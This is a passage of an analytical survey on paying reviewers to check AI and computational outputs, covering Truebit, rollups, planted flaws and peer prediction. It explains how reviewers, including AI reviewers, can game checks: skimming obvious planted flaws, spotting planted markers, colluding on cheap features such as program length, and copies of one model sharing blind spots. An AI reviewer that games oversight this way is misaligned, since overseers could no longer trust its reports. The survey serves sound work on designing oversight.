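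This limit is sometimes harmless. In the running example, investigating is not worth its cost below that same rate, so a reviewer is right to stop there. The dilemma is harmful when a missed flaw would cost far more than anyone can pay for catching it, or when the author of the output can tell that nobody is investigating.

### When the author responds

An author can sometimes save money by submitting bad work, and will do so more often if checks are rare. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) analyses this for a system in which one party, the author, runs an AI model for blockchain users and others may check the result. Let *C* be the cost of doing the work or checking it, *R* the checker's reward for catching a cheat, and *L* the checker's own loss if a cheat succeeds. The author gains *B* from cheating unnoticed and loses a deposit *S* if a checker catches it.

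No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the author is always honest, the checker stops checking, which makes cheating profitable, which makes checking worthwhile again. In equilibrium both parties act at random:

- the author cheats with probability *C*/(*R* + *L*)
- the checker checks with probability (*B* + *C*)/(*B* + *S*)

Suppose *C* = 1, *R* = 50, *L* = 0, *B* = 10 and *S* = 100. The author cheats 2% of the time and the checker looks 10% of the time, so 1.8% of outputs are bad and go unnoticed. Raising the author's deposit to 1,000 does not reduce cheating. The checker then looks only 1.1% of the time, and the share of unnoticed bad outputs rises to almost 2%. Doubling the checker's reward halves the cheating.

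Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, reaches a similar conclusion for *rollups*, which process transactions away from the main blockchain and treat the results as correct unless someone proves an error, usually within seven days. In Landis's model, a checker can also challenge a result without having looked at it. For one example, take a search that costs 1/24 of the deposit, a reward of half the deposit and a gain from cheating of 24 deposits. The equilibrium has the author cheating one time in 12 and the checker searching 96% of the time. (Landis's own solution has the author cheating about 30% of the time, but the checker would then do better by always searching.)

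Landis suggests random checks that the system carries out regardless of how the author is expected to behave. In the opML example, the author would stop cheating if the overseer committed to checking just over 10% of outputs. This is hardly more checking than in the equilibrium, where the author still cheats 2% of the time. It works because a committed overseer keeps checking after the cheating stops. But with Landis's numbers, the overseer would have to check more than 96% of results, and an overseer that delegates these checks must again find a way to ensure that they are done.

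### Incentive collapse

Honest mistakes also make checking more expensive. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School find that the pay needed to keep people vigilant when they supervise an AI rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. They call this the *human-AI contracting paradox*. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an organisation may respond by delaying the better AI, using it without supervision, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Supervision costs less if the AI fails on predictable kinds of task, because people can then concentrate on those. Pay alone may not be enough, however. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare errors, and that even motivated supervisors have limited capacity.

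*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalises the result to people who check an AI system's answers, such as annotators who correct a model's suggested labels. The AI is wrong with probability *p*. The checker chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, at cost *c*(*e*), and corrects a wrong answer with probability *q*(*e*). The final answer is therefore right with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)). The overseer observes only whether final answers are right, and payments cannot be negative.

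If pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers, Yin and colleagues prove that sustaining a given effort costs at least a constant times 1/*p*. To see why, let the probability of detection equal the effort, and let effort cost *e*²/2. A checker who receives *R* for each correct answer expects

*R*(1 − *p*(1 − *e*)) − *e*²/2,

and does best by choosing *e* = *Rp*. If the AI is wrong once in a hundred tasks, an effort of 0.5 requires *R* = 50. The checker collects that on nearly every task, for an average of 49.75. The effort itself costs the checker only 0.125.

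Their second theorem covers any payment rule under which a correct answer never lowers pay, including rules based on only a random sample of answers. For a risk-neutral checker, the average payment must still grow at least in proportion to log(1/*p*), so it grows without limit as errors become rarer.

The proof of this second theorem assumes that one fixed rule must sustain the effort at every error rate. An overseer that knows *p* can sometimes do much better. In the example, it could pay about 82 for a batch of 100 tasks only if every final answer is right. The checker would again choose an effort of 0.5 and earn the payment 61% of the time, for an average of about 0.50 per task. However, the overseer would have to find out whether all 100 answers were right, and the batches would have to grow as errors became rarer.

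### A bounty for each find

Almost all of the checker's 49.75 is payment for work that the AI has done. The AI's answer is right 99% of the time without help, which accounts for 49.50 at 50 per correct answer. The remaining 0.25 pays for corrections.

The overseer could pay only for corrections, with a bounty for each confirmed find. The checker then expects a net payoff of *p* × *e* × bounty − *e*²/2, so an effort of 0.5 requires a bounty of 50. The checker earns the bounty on one task in 200, so the average payment is 0.25 per task.

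This does not contradict the theorems, because they apply to payments based on whether the final answer is right. A correct final answer looks the same whether the AI got it right or the checker repaired it. A bounty also depends on whether the original answer was wrong and whether this checker found the error.

A bounty equal to the harm from a missed error also reduces effort by the right amount as errors become rarer. Suppose that harm is 50 and the probability that an answer is wrong is p. The best effort is then 50*p, which is 0.5 when one answer in a hundred is wrong and 0.05 when one in a thousand is. A bounty of 50 produces exactly these levels. If the harm from each error stays the same, paying to keep effort constant would waste money. An overseer needs constant effort if the remaining errors become more harmful as they become rarer, or if a strategic author would take advantage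 of less checking.

Large bounties also give reviewers a reason to invent or plant flaws. If the overseer wrongly confirms one invented flaw in a hundred, a reviewer that invents a flaw in every output earns 0.50 per task without doing any work, while an honest reviewer earns 0.125 after costs. A reviewer that works with the author or can edit the output can also plant flaws and collect 50 for each. An operator that dislikes risk will want extra pay for work that goes unrewarded 199 times out of 200.

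### Planting flaws

Yin and colleagues propose making errors more common by planting them. For each task, with probability *ρ*, the overseer replaces the AI's answer with one it knows to be wrong. They call these *sentinel* tasks. The checker receives a bonus *b* for correcting each planted error and nothing for correcting real ones. In the example, the checker expects a net payoff of *ρbe* − *e*²/2 and so chooses effort *e* = *ρb*, whatever the real error rate. If the overseer plants errors in 5% of tasks and pays a bonus of 10, the effort is 0.5 and the average payment per task is 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25.

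| Payment that induces an effort of 0.5 | Amount, if *p* is 1% | Amount, if *p* is 0.1% | How often the checker earns it, if *p* is 1% | Average payment per task, if *p* is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For each correct final answer | 50 | 500 | 199 tasks in 200 | 49.75 |
| For each real error found | 50 | 500 | 1 task in 200 | 0.25 |
| For each planted error found | 10 | 10 | 1 task in 40 | 0.25 |

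Paying a bounty for real flaws costs the same on average as paying reviewers to find planted ones, but planting keeps the prize small. The overseer also doesn't have to judge which reported flaws are real. With ordinary spot checks, where the overseer re-examines a random sample of outputs, the overseer would have to check 100 outputs on average to find one real flaw. A reviewer who approved the other 99 without investigating them would be right.

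The overseer has to make each planted flaw and gets no useful work from that task. It must also require more than a verdict, because a reviewer that only had to say "flawed" could say so every time and collect an average of 0.50 per task. In the model, the checker must supply the right answer, and an AI reviewer would have to point to the actual flaw.

Yin and colleagues also work out which bonus gives the overseer the most precise statistical estimate for its money. If the share of planted tasks is fixed and each task has a fixed cost, the overseer should spend as much on bonuses as on the fixed costs. With a fixed cost of 0.25 per task, this gives the bonus of 10 in the example. A smaller bonus would waste the fixed cost on careless answers, and a larger one would buy effort that gets steadily more expensive.

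Their experiments tested this design on a survey about the 2020 US presidential election and on protein data. To reach the same precision as three comparison methods, it needed about 80% less money for the survey and 70% less for the protein data. But the checkers were simulated and programmed to respond to bonuses as the theory predicts. The design still did better than the other methods when the simulated checkers made only 25% to 75% of the predicted effort. These results show how much money the design would save if people behaved roughly this way, but they are not evidence that people or AI reviewers do. The published pseudocode also leaves the bonuses out of the cost of each task. If the simulations did the same, counting the bonuses could double that cost and reduce an 80% saving to 60%.

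A developer can also use planted flaws in training. In the earlier GRPO example, training discouraged investigation because most outputs were sound. If the developer planted enough flaws that more than half of the outputs were flawed, training would encourage investigation, by the same calculation. But a reviewer trained this way might come to expect flaws and condemn too many sound outputs once deployed.

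### Flaws that reviewers recognise

A checker who can tell which tasks are planted will work only on those. In the model, effort on an ordinary task depends on the checker's estimate of the chance that the task is planted. Yin and colleagues conclude that imperfect recognition weakens the incentive to work on ordinary tasks and perfect recognition removes it.

The overseer can also be misled when the reviewer recognizes planted flaws. Suppose half of the planted flaws in the example have some giveaway, such as an unusual style. The reviewer makes the full effort on those and finds them all. Only about 2.6% of the remaining tasks have planted flaws, so its effort there falls to 0.26. The overseer sees the share of planted flaws found rise from 50% to 63%, while the share of real flaws found falls from 50% to 26%. To notice this, the overseer would have to compare the reviewer's success on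 planted flaws with how often it had caught real flaws that came to light later.

Yin and colleagues recommend planting the AI's own past mistakes, which people have since corrected. Because these are real errors, they look authentic, but the supply is limited. Altering correct answers is easier at scale but more likely to leave signs of the change.

The risk is probably greater with AI reviewers than with people. Training on thousands of planted flaws teaches the model to use whatever helps it find them, including traces of how the overseer made them, and every copy of the model then shares that knowledge. Using past mistakes instead of planted flaws can also fail, if the model remembers the corrections from its training.

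### Flaws that are too easy to find

A planted flaw might be indistinguishable in style from a real one and still be easier to find. Yin and colleagues argue that this need not matter when finding an error takes far more work than correcting it. A proofreader has to read the whole text to find even a simple planted mistake and will come across the real ones on the way.

The argument fails if a quick look is enough to find the planted flaws. Suppose skimming costs 0.05 and finds 90% of planted flaws but only 20% of real ones, while careful work costs 0.30 and finds all the planted flaws and 80% of the real ones. With flaws planted in 5% of outputs and a bonus of 10, skimming earns 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40 and careful work earns 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. The reviewer skims, and the overseer sees a detection rate of 90%. The bonus would have to be above 50 for careful work to earn more than skimming. If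 the planted flaws were as hard to find as the real ones, the bonus of 10 would be enough.

Making flaws that are hard to find can take a lot of computing. Zhao and colleagues considered planting false records of an AI model's training. If the whole record is false, a checker can expose it by examining a single stage and has no reason to examine the rest. If most of the record is genuine, producing it takes almost as much computing as real training. Yin and colleagues describe another difficulty, which arises with numerical answers. A careful checker may reasonably accept a small planted error as close enough, while a large one is obvious.

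### Forced errors in Truebit

Teutsch and Reitwießner built planted errors into Truebit, a system that lets programs on Ethereum hand large computations to an outside *solver*. Anyone can challenge the solver's answer. The two sides then narrow their disagreement to a single step, which the Ethereum network recomputes, so it can confirm a real error reliably with little computation. But if everyone expected the answers to be right, neither a flat fee nor a bounty would get anyone to check them.

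Truebit therefore forces solvers to give a wrong answer about once in a thousand tasks, and pays a jackpot to whoever catches it. The jackpot must be at least 1,000 times the cost of a check. The solver first commits to one right and one wrong answer. A random draw then determines which one it submits, and only the solver sees the result until checkers have decided whether to challenge.

Landis doubts that deliberate mistakes would work in rollups, for two reasons. Probably only some participants would make them, such as members of the foundation behind the system, and checkers might then examine only those participants' work. Someone would also have to pay for the deposits lost when checkers caught the mistakes. Truebit avoids the first problem by forcing errors on all solvers at random. It covers the cost by taxing customers, and Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate the tax at 5 to 50 times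 the cost of the computation.

Teutsch and Reitwießner call the attraction of the jackpots the system's "Achilles' heel". One checker could enter many challenges under different names to take a larger share, so the system halves the total jackpot with each additional challenge. But an attacker can then destroy a jackpot by challenging a hundred times. After a few such losses, honest checkers might leave, and the attacker could submit a false result. Their defence is to have checkers choose tasks at random. With an average of five checkers per task, the chance that at least one examines any given result is above 99%.

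A solver can also publish its secret number early to reveal that no jackpot is available, so that checkers ignore its false answer. Under an amendment, a solver that does this loses its deposit, and half of it goes to whoever reports the leak.

Planted flaws can also end up in outputs that get used. Suppose an overseer plants flaws in 5% of outputs, 1% have real flaws, and the reviewer misses half of each kind. Then 2.5% of outputs leave the review with a planted flaw, five times the 0.5% that leave with a real one, so the overseer must restore the original of every output it altered.

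After a forced error in Truebit, the solver was supposed to reveal the right answer it had prepared, but Sina Habibian and Harley Swick noticed that a dishonest solver could prepare two wrong answers. Checkers would catch the first and collect the jackpot, then ignore the second because it carried no prize, so the system would accept that wrong answer. In the amended version, checkers state which of the two answers they dispute before they know which one the solver has submitted. An overseer that plants flaws faces the same danger if nobody has a reason to check the version it restores.

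### Rewards for looking without planting harm

Zhao and colleagues avoid the danger of escape by planting something harmless. In their system, an AI model is trained in many stages, each using a specified sequence of random numbers. The trainer secretly completes some stages with one of two alternative sequences. These stages, called *flags*, are just as good as the others, but a checker can identify them only by repeating the computation. A checker who finds a mismatch must also work out which alternative was used. Guessing loses money on average, because a guess is wrong half the time and a wrong answer costs more than a correct one earns. With a fifth of the stages flagged, Zhao and colleagues set the reward for each flag above 11 times the cost of checking one stage. The reward need not rise as cheating becomes rarer.

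Landis proposes a similar scheme for rollups, with hidden rewards that checkers would find by searching properly but not by challenging blindly. If the average reward per search is at least the cost of searching, checkers gain by searching even when every author is honest.

Conway and colleagues use a penalty instead. A checker must respond if a code calculated from its own address and the correct result falls below a set threshold. It can tell whether it must respond only by computing the result, and it loses a deposit if it fails to respond when it should. In their example, a computation costs $0.001, the checker must respond once in a thousand tasks, and the deposit is $1. The deposit should be slightly more than $1, since the expected penalty has to exceed the cost of the computation and at $1 the two are equal. The scheme adds about $0.002 to the cost of each task.

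All three schemes reward a checker for doing a search or computation, not for judging well. That is enough when checking means repeating a fixed calculation. An overseer could use the last scheme to check that a reviewer had run a given set of tests, provided the tests always produce the same output. But much of a reviewer's work is deciding which tests to run, and no code can confirm that it chose well. A reviewer might also search a program for hidden markers without considering whether the program works.

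*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes dropping forced errors and jackpots. Several solvers would do the same task, and a dispute would begin if their answers differed. Every chosen solver would have to submit an answer, which the others' answers can expose as wrong, whereas a checker in the original Truebit could skip the check and say nothing.

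## Paying reviewers by comparison with each other

An overseer that will never learn the truth about an output can still ask two or more reviewers to judge it and pay each one based on how its report relates to the others'. This is called *peer prediction*. The first version, published by Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser in 2005, required the designer to know how closely the reviewers' information was correlated. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two later approaches that avoid this requirement. One has participants reveal the correlation through their answers about a single task, and the other compares their reports across many similar tasks. The second suits overseers better because they usually have many outputs to check.

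### Payment for agreement

The simplest rule pays two reviewers whenever their verdicts match. In the running example, one output in ten is flawed and investigating costs 1. Suppose a match pays 10 and the other reviewer investigates. A reviewer that also investigates always matches, so it earns 9 after costs. One that says "sound" without reading the output matches nine times out of ten, so it also earns 9 on average. A match must therefore pay at least 10 to make investigating worthwhile.

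However, if both reviewers say "sound" without reading anything, they always match and each keeps 10. Neither would gain by investigating alone. Raising the payment to 100 doesn't help, because two diligent reviewers would keep 99 each and two lazy ones would keep 100 each.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, consider the same problem with online workers, who might declare every image free of objectionable content without looking. If two workers agree about a single image, the employer can't tell whether they both looked or both always give the same answer. Having many images lets the employer distinguish these cases, because workers who always give the same answer also match when one worker's answer about one image is compared with the other's answer about an unrelated image.

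### Subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway

Suppose reviewers A and B both judge program 1, while A alone judges program 2 and B alone judges program 3. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, each earns 1 if their verdicts on program 1 match, and loses 1 if A's verdict on program 2 matches B's verdict on program 3. The reviewers don't know which programs the overseer will use for which comparison.

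| What the reviewers do | Chance of agreeing on the same output | Chance of agreeing on different outputs | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both investigate | 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| One investigates, the other always says "sound" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Both always say "sound" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both condemn one output in ten at random | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |

The 0.82 is the chance that two unrelated outputs are both sound (0.81) or both flawed (0.01). A reviewer that doesn't investigate earns nothing on average, whatever the other reviewer does. The overseer has to multiply all the payments by at least 1/0.18, or about 5.6, to cover the cost of investigating.

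If the flaw rate is *p* and each reviewer is right with probability *a*, independently of the other, the average payment is

2(2*a* − 1)²*p*(1 − *p*).

The paper's closed form omits the factor of 2 that appears in the line above it. Reviewers that are right 90% of the time earn 0.115 instead of 0.18.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that it is an equilibrium for everyone to investigate and report honestly, and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more. This holds even if the reviewers differ in skill and treat some tasks differently from others. The lazy equilibria still exist, but they pay less than honest work. Reviewers would earn just as much if they all investigated and then reported the opposite of what they found, but they would have no reason to do so.

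The payment shrinks as flaws become rarer. Two diligent reviewers earn 0.0198 at a flaw rate of 1% and 0.002 at 0.1%, so the multiplier has to rise from 5.6 to about 51 in the first case and 501 in the second. When few outputs have flaws, careful reviewers' verdicts match almost as often on different outputs as on the same one, which leaves little extra agreement to pay for. Dasgupta and Ghosh acknowledge this problem and assume that the designer knows some limit on how heavily the tasks can favor one answer.

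Limited liability makes this scheme expensive. A reviewer can lose 1 on a comparison, so Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding 1 to every payment when payments must not be negative. With the multiplier of 5.6, a diligent reviewer would then receive about 6.6 per output and a lazy one 5.6. Two diligent reviewers would cost about 13, more than the 10 that the information is worth. When the truth comes out later, the cheapest payments for one reviewer average only 2.

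### More than two verdicts

Reviewers often grade flaws by severity, but under this rule they can earn more by giving every flaw the same grade. Suppose half of the flaws are minor and half are serious, and two careful reviewers always agree on whether there is a flaw but give it the same grade only 60% of the time. The reviewers earn 0.145 on average if both report honestly and 0.18 if both call every flaw serious.

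Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, correct this with a rule called *Correlated Agreement*. For every pair of possible reports *i* and *j*, let

Δ(*i*, *j*) = P(*i* and *j* on the same task) − P(*i*) × P(*j*).

Two reports count as a match if Δ is positive, meaning that they occur together more often than they would by chance. In the example, "minor" and "serious" match each other because both indicate a flaw. Honest reviewers earn 0.18 and cannot earn more by blurring.

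They have nothing to lose from it either. Shnayder and colleagues call their guarantee *informed truthfulness*, which means that no combination of strategies pays more than honest reporting, and any strategy that avoids looking pays strictly less. Other strategies that require looking may tie with honesty. Dasgupta and Ghosh achieved a stronger guarantee for two verdicts, which rules out such ties except when everyone relabels their reports in the same way. Shnayder and colleagues prove that for some patterns of correlation among three or more verdicts, no rule in this family can provide the stronger guarantee. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) gives a simple test for Correlated Agreement. If no two rows and no two columns of Δ have the same pattern of signs, honesty is strictly best when the other reviewer is honest. "Minor" and "serious" fail this test, so an overseer that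 needs to know how bad a flaw is would have to pay for that some other way.

Shnayder and colleagues checked how common the problem is using 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses, covering 104 questions. The simpler rule was safe from blurring for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none of those with four or five. The overseer needs to know only the signs of Δ, which it can estimate from the reports if there are many tasks.

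### Comparing reports on planted markers

Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, apply peer prediction to the verifier's dilemma, in which nobody checks work that is almost always honest. Payment rules based on how much one report reveals about another fail here, because the chance of finding a real problem is close to zero and hard to estimate. They therefore plant harmless markers at a known rate, like the flags described earlier, and pay each checker according to how its report compares with another checker's. Nobody has to decide which checker was right, which matters on a blockchain with no trusted authority.

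They find the payments with a linear program. A checker that looks and reports honestly must earn at least its cost plus a margin *δ*, a false report after looking must earn at most the cost minus *δ*, and any report made without looking must lose at least *δ*. For example, suppose a fifth of the outputs carry a marker, investigating costs 1 and always finds it, and *δ* is 0.5. These payments work:

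| Reviewer's report | Other reviewer reports no marker | Other reviewer reports a marker |
|---|---|---|
| No marker | 1.5 | −8.5 |
| Marker | −1 | 1.5 |

A diligent reviewer keeps 0.5. One that always says "no marker" expects 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 8.5 = −0.5, as does one that always claims a marker. The payments don't have to grow as real flaws become rarer. Zhao and colleagues prove that suitable payments exist under mild conditions, and they extend the rule to larger groups by averaging scores across all pairs.

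All of this assumes that the other reviewers are honest. If both reviewers in the example always say "no marker", each earns 1.5 without doing any work, three times what they would gain by working diligently. Zhao and colleagues show that their rule can withstand a small share of colluding or malicious checkers if the margins are wide and the payments small, but not widespread laziness. An overseer that planted the markers itself could avoid the equilibrium in which everyone says "no marker" by comparing each report with its own records.

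### Findings that are useless alone

Comparing reports can achieve much more under some conditions. *Essays in Mechanism Design* (Larionov, 2022) includes a result, joint with Hien Pham, Takuro Yamashita and Shuguang Zhu, about a designer who learns the state of the world only from agents' reports. The agents can acquire costly and possibly correlated signals. With four or more agents, the designer can implement any decision rule, including the efficient one, without the agents incurring any information cost. The signals are constructed so that each one alone reveals nothing about the state, but any two together reveal it completely.

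A standard trick from cryptography shows how this is possible. Let *s* be 0 if a program is sound and 1 if it is flawed, and draw a random number *a* from 0 to 4. Reviewer *i* receives the remainder when *s* + *a* × *i* is divided by 5. If the program is flawed and *a* is 2, the four reviewers receive 3, 0, 2 and 4. Each number is equally likely whether the program is sound or flawed, so no reviewer can learn anything about the program from its own number. Any two numbers determine both *a* and *s*. If one reviewer lies, the other three numbers still give the same *a* and *s*, so the overseer can identify the liar and ignore its report. With three reviewers, the overseer can tell that somebody lied but not who, so it has to be able to fine all of them.

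The cost is zero because an agent's cost in the model depends on what it learns about the state, and each agent learns nothing. This assumption doesn't suit reviewers. Somebody has to find out whether the program is flawed before anyone can split the answer into pieces, and running a test takes effort whether or not the result is informative. The scheme also fails if two reviewers share their numbers. Larionov and Yamashita show that an intermediary can't achieve the ideal outcome with only two agents, a buyer and a seller whose costs depend on how much uncertainty they remove.

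### Agreeing on something cheap

The models so far assume that a reviewer sees either the truth, perhaps with some error, or nothing. But a reviewer who only glances at a program still sees its length, formatting and number of comments. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that reviewers can earn more by basing their reports on such features than by doing the work.

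Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule illustrates the problem. Suppose half of all programs are longer than 200 lines, and both reviewers condemn exactly those. They always agree on the same program and agree half the time on different ones, so they earn 0.5. Honest reviewers earn 0.18 and also have to investigate. Reviewers can earn more than honest ones by reporting any feature they can both see at a glance, if between 10% and 90% of the outputs have it. Planting flaws until half of the outputs were flawed would raise the payment for the truth to 0.5, but this only matches the payment for the best such feature, and finding the truth would still take more effort.

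Gao and colleagues prove that every payment rule has this weakness if it uses only the reports and doesn't depend on knowing how the reviewers' information is distributed. For any such rule, there are situations in which all the reviewers would be better off reporting an easily observed feature instead of the truth. This is because the feature can have the same statistical pattern as the truth. The rule then has to pay the same for both, but the truth takes more effort to find.

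An older rule from Boi Faltings and colleagues shows this almost exactly. It pays for a match in inverse proportion to how common the report is. In the running example, a match on "flawed" pays 10 and a match on "sound" pays 1.11. The V-shaped scoring rule pays the same amounts, but it compares the report with the truth instead of another reviewer's report. Two diligent reviewers each receive 2 on average and keep 1. Two reviewers that base their reports on program length always match, receive 2 per match, and keep all of it.

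Experiments with people give mixed evidence on whether reviewers would actually do this. Gao and colleagues cite several in which participants reported truthfully under peer prediction and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers. Honest work also remains an equilibrium in the examples above, so a reviewer that expects the others to investigate has no reason to switch to program length.

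### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

People would have to agree somehow to coordinate on program length, but copies of one model need no agreement because they share habits. If a developer trained the copies with a reward for matching each other, it would reinforce any habit that made them match. That could include judging programs by appearance, which uses less compute than running tests.

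Copies also miss many of the same flaws, and peer prediction pays them for it. With two possible verdicts, Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment equals twice the covariance between the two reviewers' reports. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of flaws and never raises a false alarm. Each earns 0.065 if they miss flaws independently and 0.113 if they miss exactly the same flaws, though in the second case the overseer learns nothing from the second report. If one reviewer then found all the flaws, including those its copy missed, its payment would fall to 0.108, so it would earn more by not looking for flaws its copy would miss.

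Several 2026 studies measured how often AI judges share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If *ρ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then *n* judges are worth about

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

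independent ones. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18. However many similar judges an overseer added, they would never be worth more than about 2.6.

When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single judge on 71.8%. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. By a rougher estimate, panels of people were worth about twice as many independent votes as the AI panel.

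Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on a separate test with clearer right answers, where the judges chose the better of two responses, the nine were still worth only 1.99. Kohli notes that the correlation might differ for code review, where a judge can find evidence that the others lack.

### Varied reviewers and occasional true checks

Using different models hardly helps in Kohli's data, since models from the same developer had only slightly more correlated errors than models from different ones. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also reports that a panel of ten judges was worth only 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed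 did not remove the shared errors.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI labelling for online shops, found more benefit from using different models. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but the correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. By the formula, nine judges from one family would be equivalent to 1.7 independent votes, and nine from different families to 2.4. The 0.53 figure is the closest available estimate of the correlation between copies of one model, but it is probably too low because judges in the same family can still differ in version or instructions. Variety therefore seems useful, but the overseer shouldn't count on it to make reviewers independent. It also does little to stop reviewers from relying on program length, which every model can see.

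If the overseer can guess which feature the reviewers are using, such as length, it can stop rewarding them for it by subtracting the agreement between reports on two programs of similar length, instead of any two programs. Reviewers that judged by length would agree on those as well and earn nothing, while honest reviewers would still earn 0.18. Shnayder and colleagues point out more generally that reviewers have no reason to switch if the truth pays more than any alternative they might report. But the overseer can't verify this for features it hasn't thought of.

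Occasional checks against the truth are a stronger remedy. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if there is any nonzero chance that a trusted person reports on each task, honest work becomes essentially the only equilibrium, even if nobody knows who the trusted people are. But their model leaves out features, such as a program's length, that reviewers can observe with little effort. Suppose everyone else condemns long programs. A reviewer that switched to reporting the truth would gain 0.18 when compared with a trusted person and lose 0.5 when compared with anyone else. Even if investigating took no effort, the switch would benefit the reviewer only if trusted people made up at least about 74% of the comparisons.

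An overseer that knows which reports it can trust can attach larger payments to them. It might then not need peer prediction, because it could pay a flat fee on the other outputs. Gao and colleagues prove that making honest work the best outcome for the reviewers never takes more true checks with the flat fee than with peer prediction. Their proof assumes a condition that every suitable peer-prediction rule they knew of satisfies.

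Suppose the overseer finds out the truth about some outputs and pays 100 times Dasgupta and Ghosh's score on those, using the truth in place of the other reviewer's report. Investigating then raises the payment on a checked output by 18. If the overseer pays a flat fee for the rest, it has to check 1/18 of the outputs, or about 5.6%, before honest work pays better. If it instead pays 10 times the peer score on the unchecked outputs, two reviewers that judge by length earn 5 on each of those, while two honest ones earn 1.8. The overseer then has to check about 20% of outputs, because peer prediction has given the reviewers something to gain from coordinating.

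The flat fee also has the advantage that investigating is a reviewer's best choice whatever the others do. Dasgupta and Ghosh dismissed random checks as too wasteful at the scale required, and Gao and colleagues count only the checks, not the money paid. But the formula for the cheapest bonus showed that rarer checks require a larger bonus but not a larger average payment. Peer prediction is therefore most useful when the overseer can never obtain the truth, which is also when it has the least protection against coordination.

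### Experiments with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Several models answer the same question at length. To score model A, a separate model, the *expert*, estimates the probability of model B's answer before and after reading A's answer. A's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. If reading A's answer doubles the probability, A scores log 2, about 0.69. Nobody needs to know the right answer, and the expert can be much weaker than the models it evaluates.

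Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same prior beliefs, honest answers are an equilibrium and no other equilibrium pays any model more. If the models' prior beliefs differ, honest answers are still approximately an equilibrium when the group is large and varied enough. The theorems don't cover collusion.

For the training experiment, the researchers took 37,079 questions from 85 subjects and hid the answers. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, answered the questions, and one copy had instructions to deceive. The expert model had only 135 million parameters. They first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then trained it on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. This second step restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a model judge the answers directly, even one with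 7 billion parameters.

For evaluation, weak experts often did better than strong ones. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. A 7-billion-parameter model judging answers directly reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror who relies on witnesses only when unable to work out the case alone. An overseer with a capable judge would therefore do better to use it directly. Peer prediction also takes more computing. A run with two models takes 20 to 80 GPU hours, while judging one model directly takes 10 to 30.

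Across topics, the correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge. The scores also depended on who else was answering. When two or three of the four copies were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter expert scored the deceptive answers higher than the honest ones. A much smaller expert did better, though its results were mixed when three copies were deceptive. This is a danger when the reviewers are copies of one model, because they probably share each other's habits.

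Like the calibration experiments described earlier, these test honesty, not effort, because the models paid nothing for looking.

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (2025), Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan include effort in a model of the people who compare pairs of AI answers to produce training data. Each annotator chooses how hard to work and whether to report honestly. The researchers define three properties that a payment rule should have: *uninformed equilibrium incompatibility*, *ω-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility* and *effort competitiveness*. They also propose a rule, *Acyclic Peer Agreement*. They hope to prove that it has all three properties but have not yet done so, and they report no experiment with annotators.

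## Paying for checkable evidence and metered compute

Comparing reviewers gives the overseer little protection when the reviewers share blind spots, but the overseer can also ask for something it can check directly. It can check the verdict if it eventually learns whether the output was flawed, and scoring rules pay for the verdict on that basis. It can also check the evidence for the verdict, such as an input that makes a program crash, or the work done, meaning which model ran, on what, and for how long. An overseer that pays for evidence or work doesn't have to wait to learn whether the output was flawed. However, most outputs are sound, which leaves the reviewer with no such evidence to show, and a reviewer can do a lot of work without learning anything.

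### What a reviewer can prove

A reviewer that finds a flaw can often demonstrate it by giving the overseer something to check, such as an input that breaks the program or the line of a proof that doesn't follow. A reviewer that searches thoroughly and finds nothing has no comparable evidence of its search, because a reviewer that never searched can send the same report.

*Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2026) studies an agent who searches for evidence and then chooses what to show a principal. The principal sees the evidence shown but not the search. The agent can always say that she has no evidence, so any payment for that message also goes to agents who didn't search.

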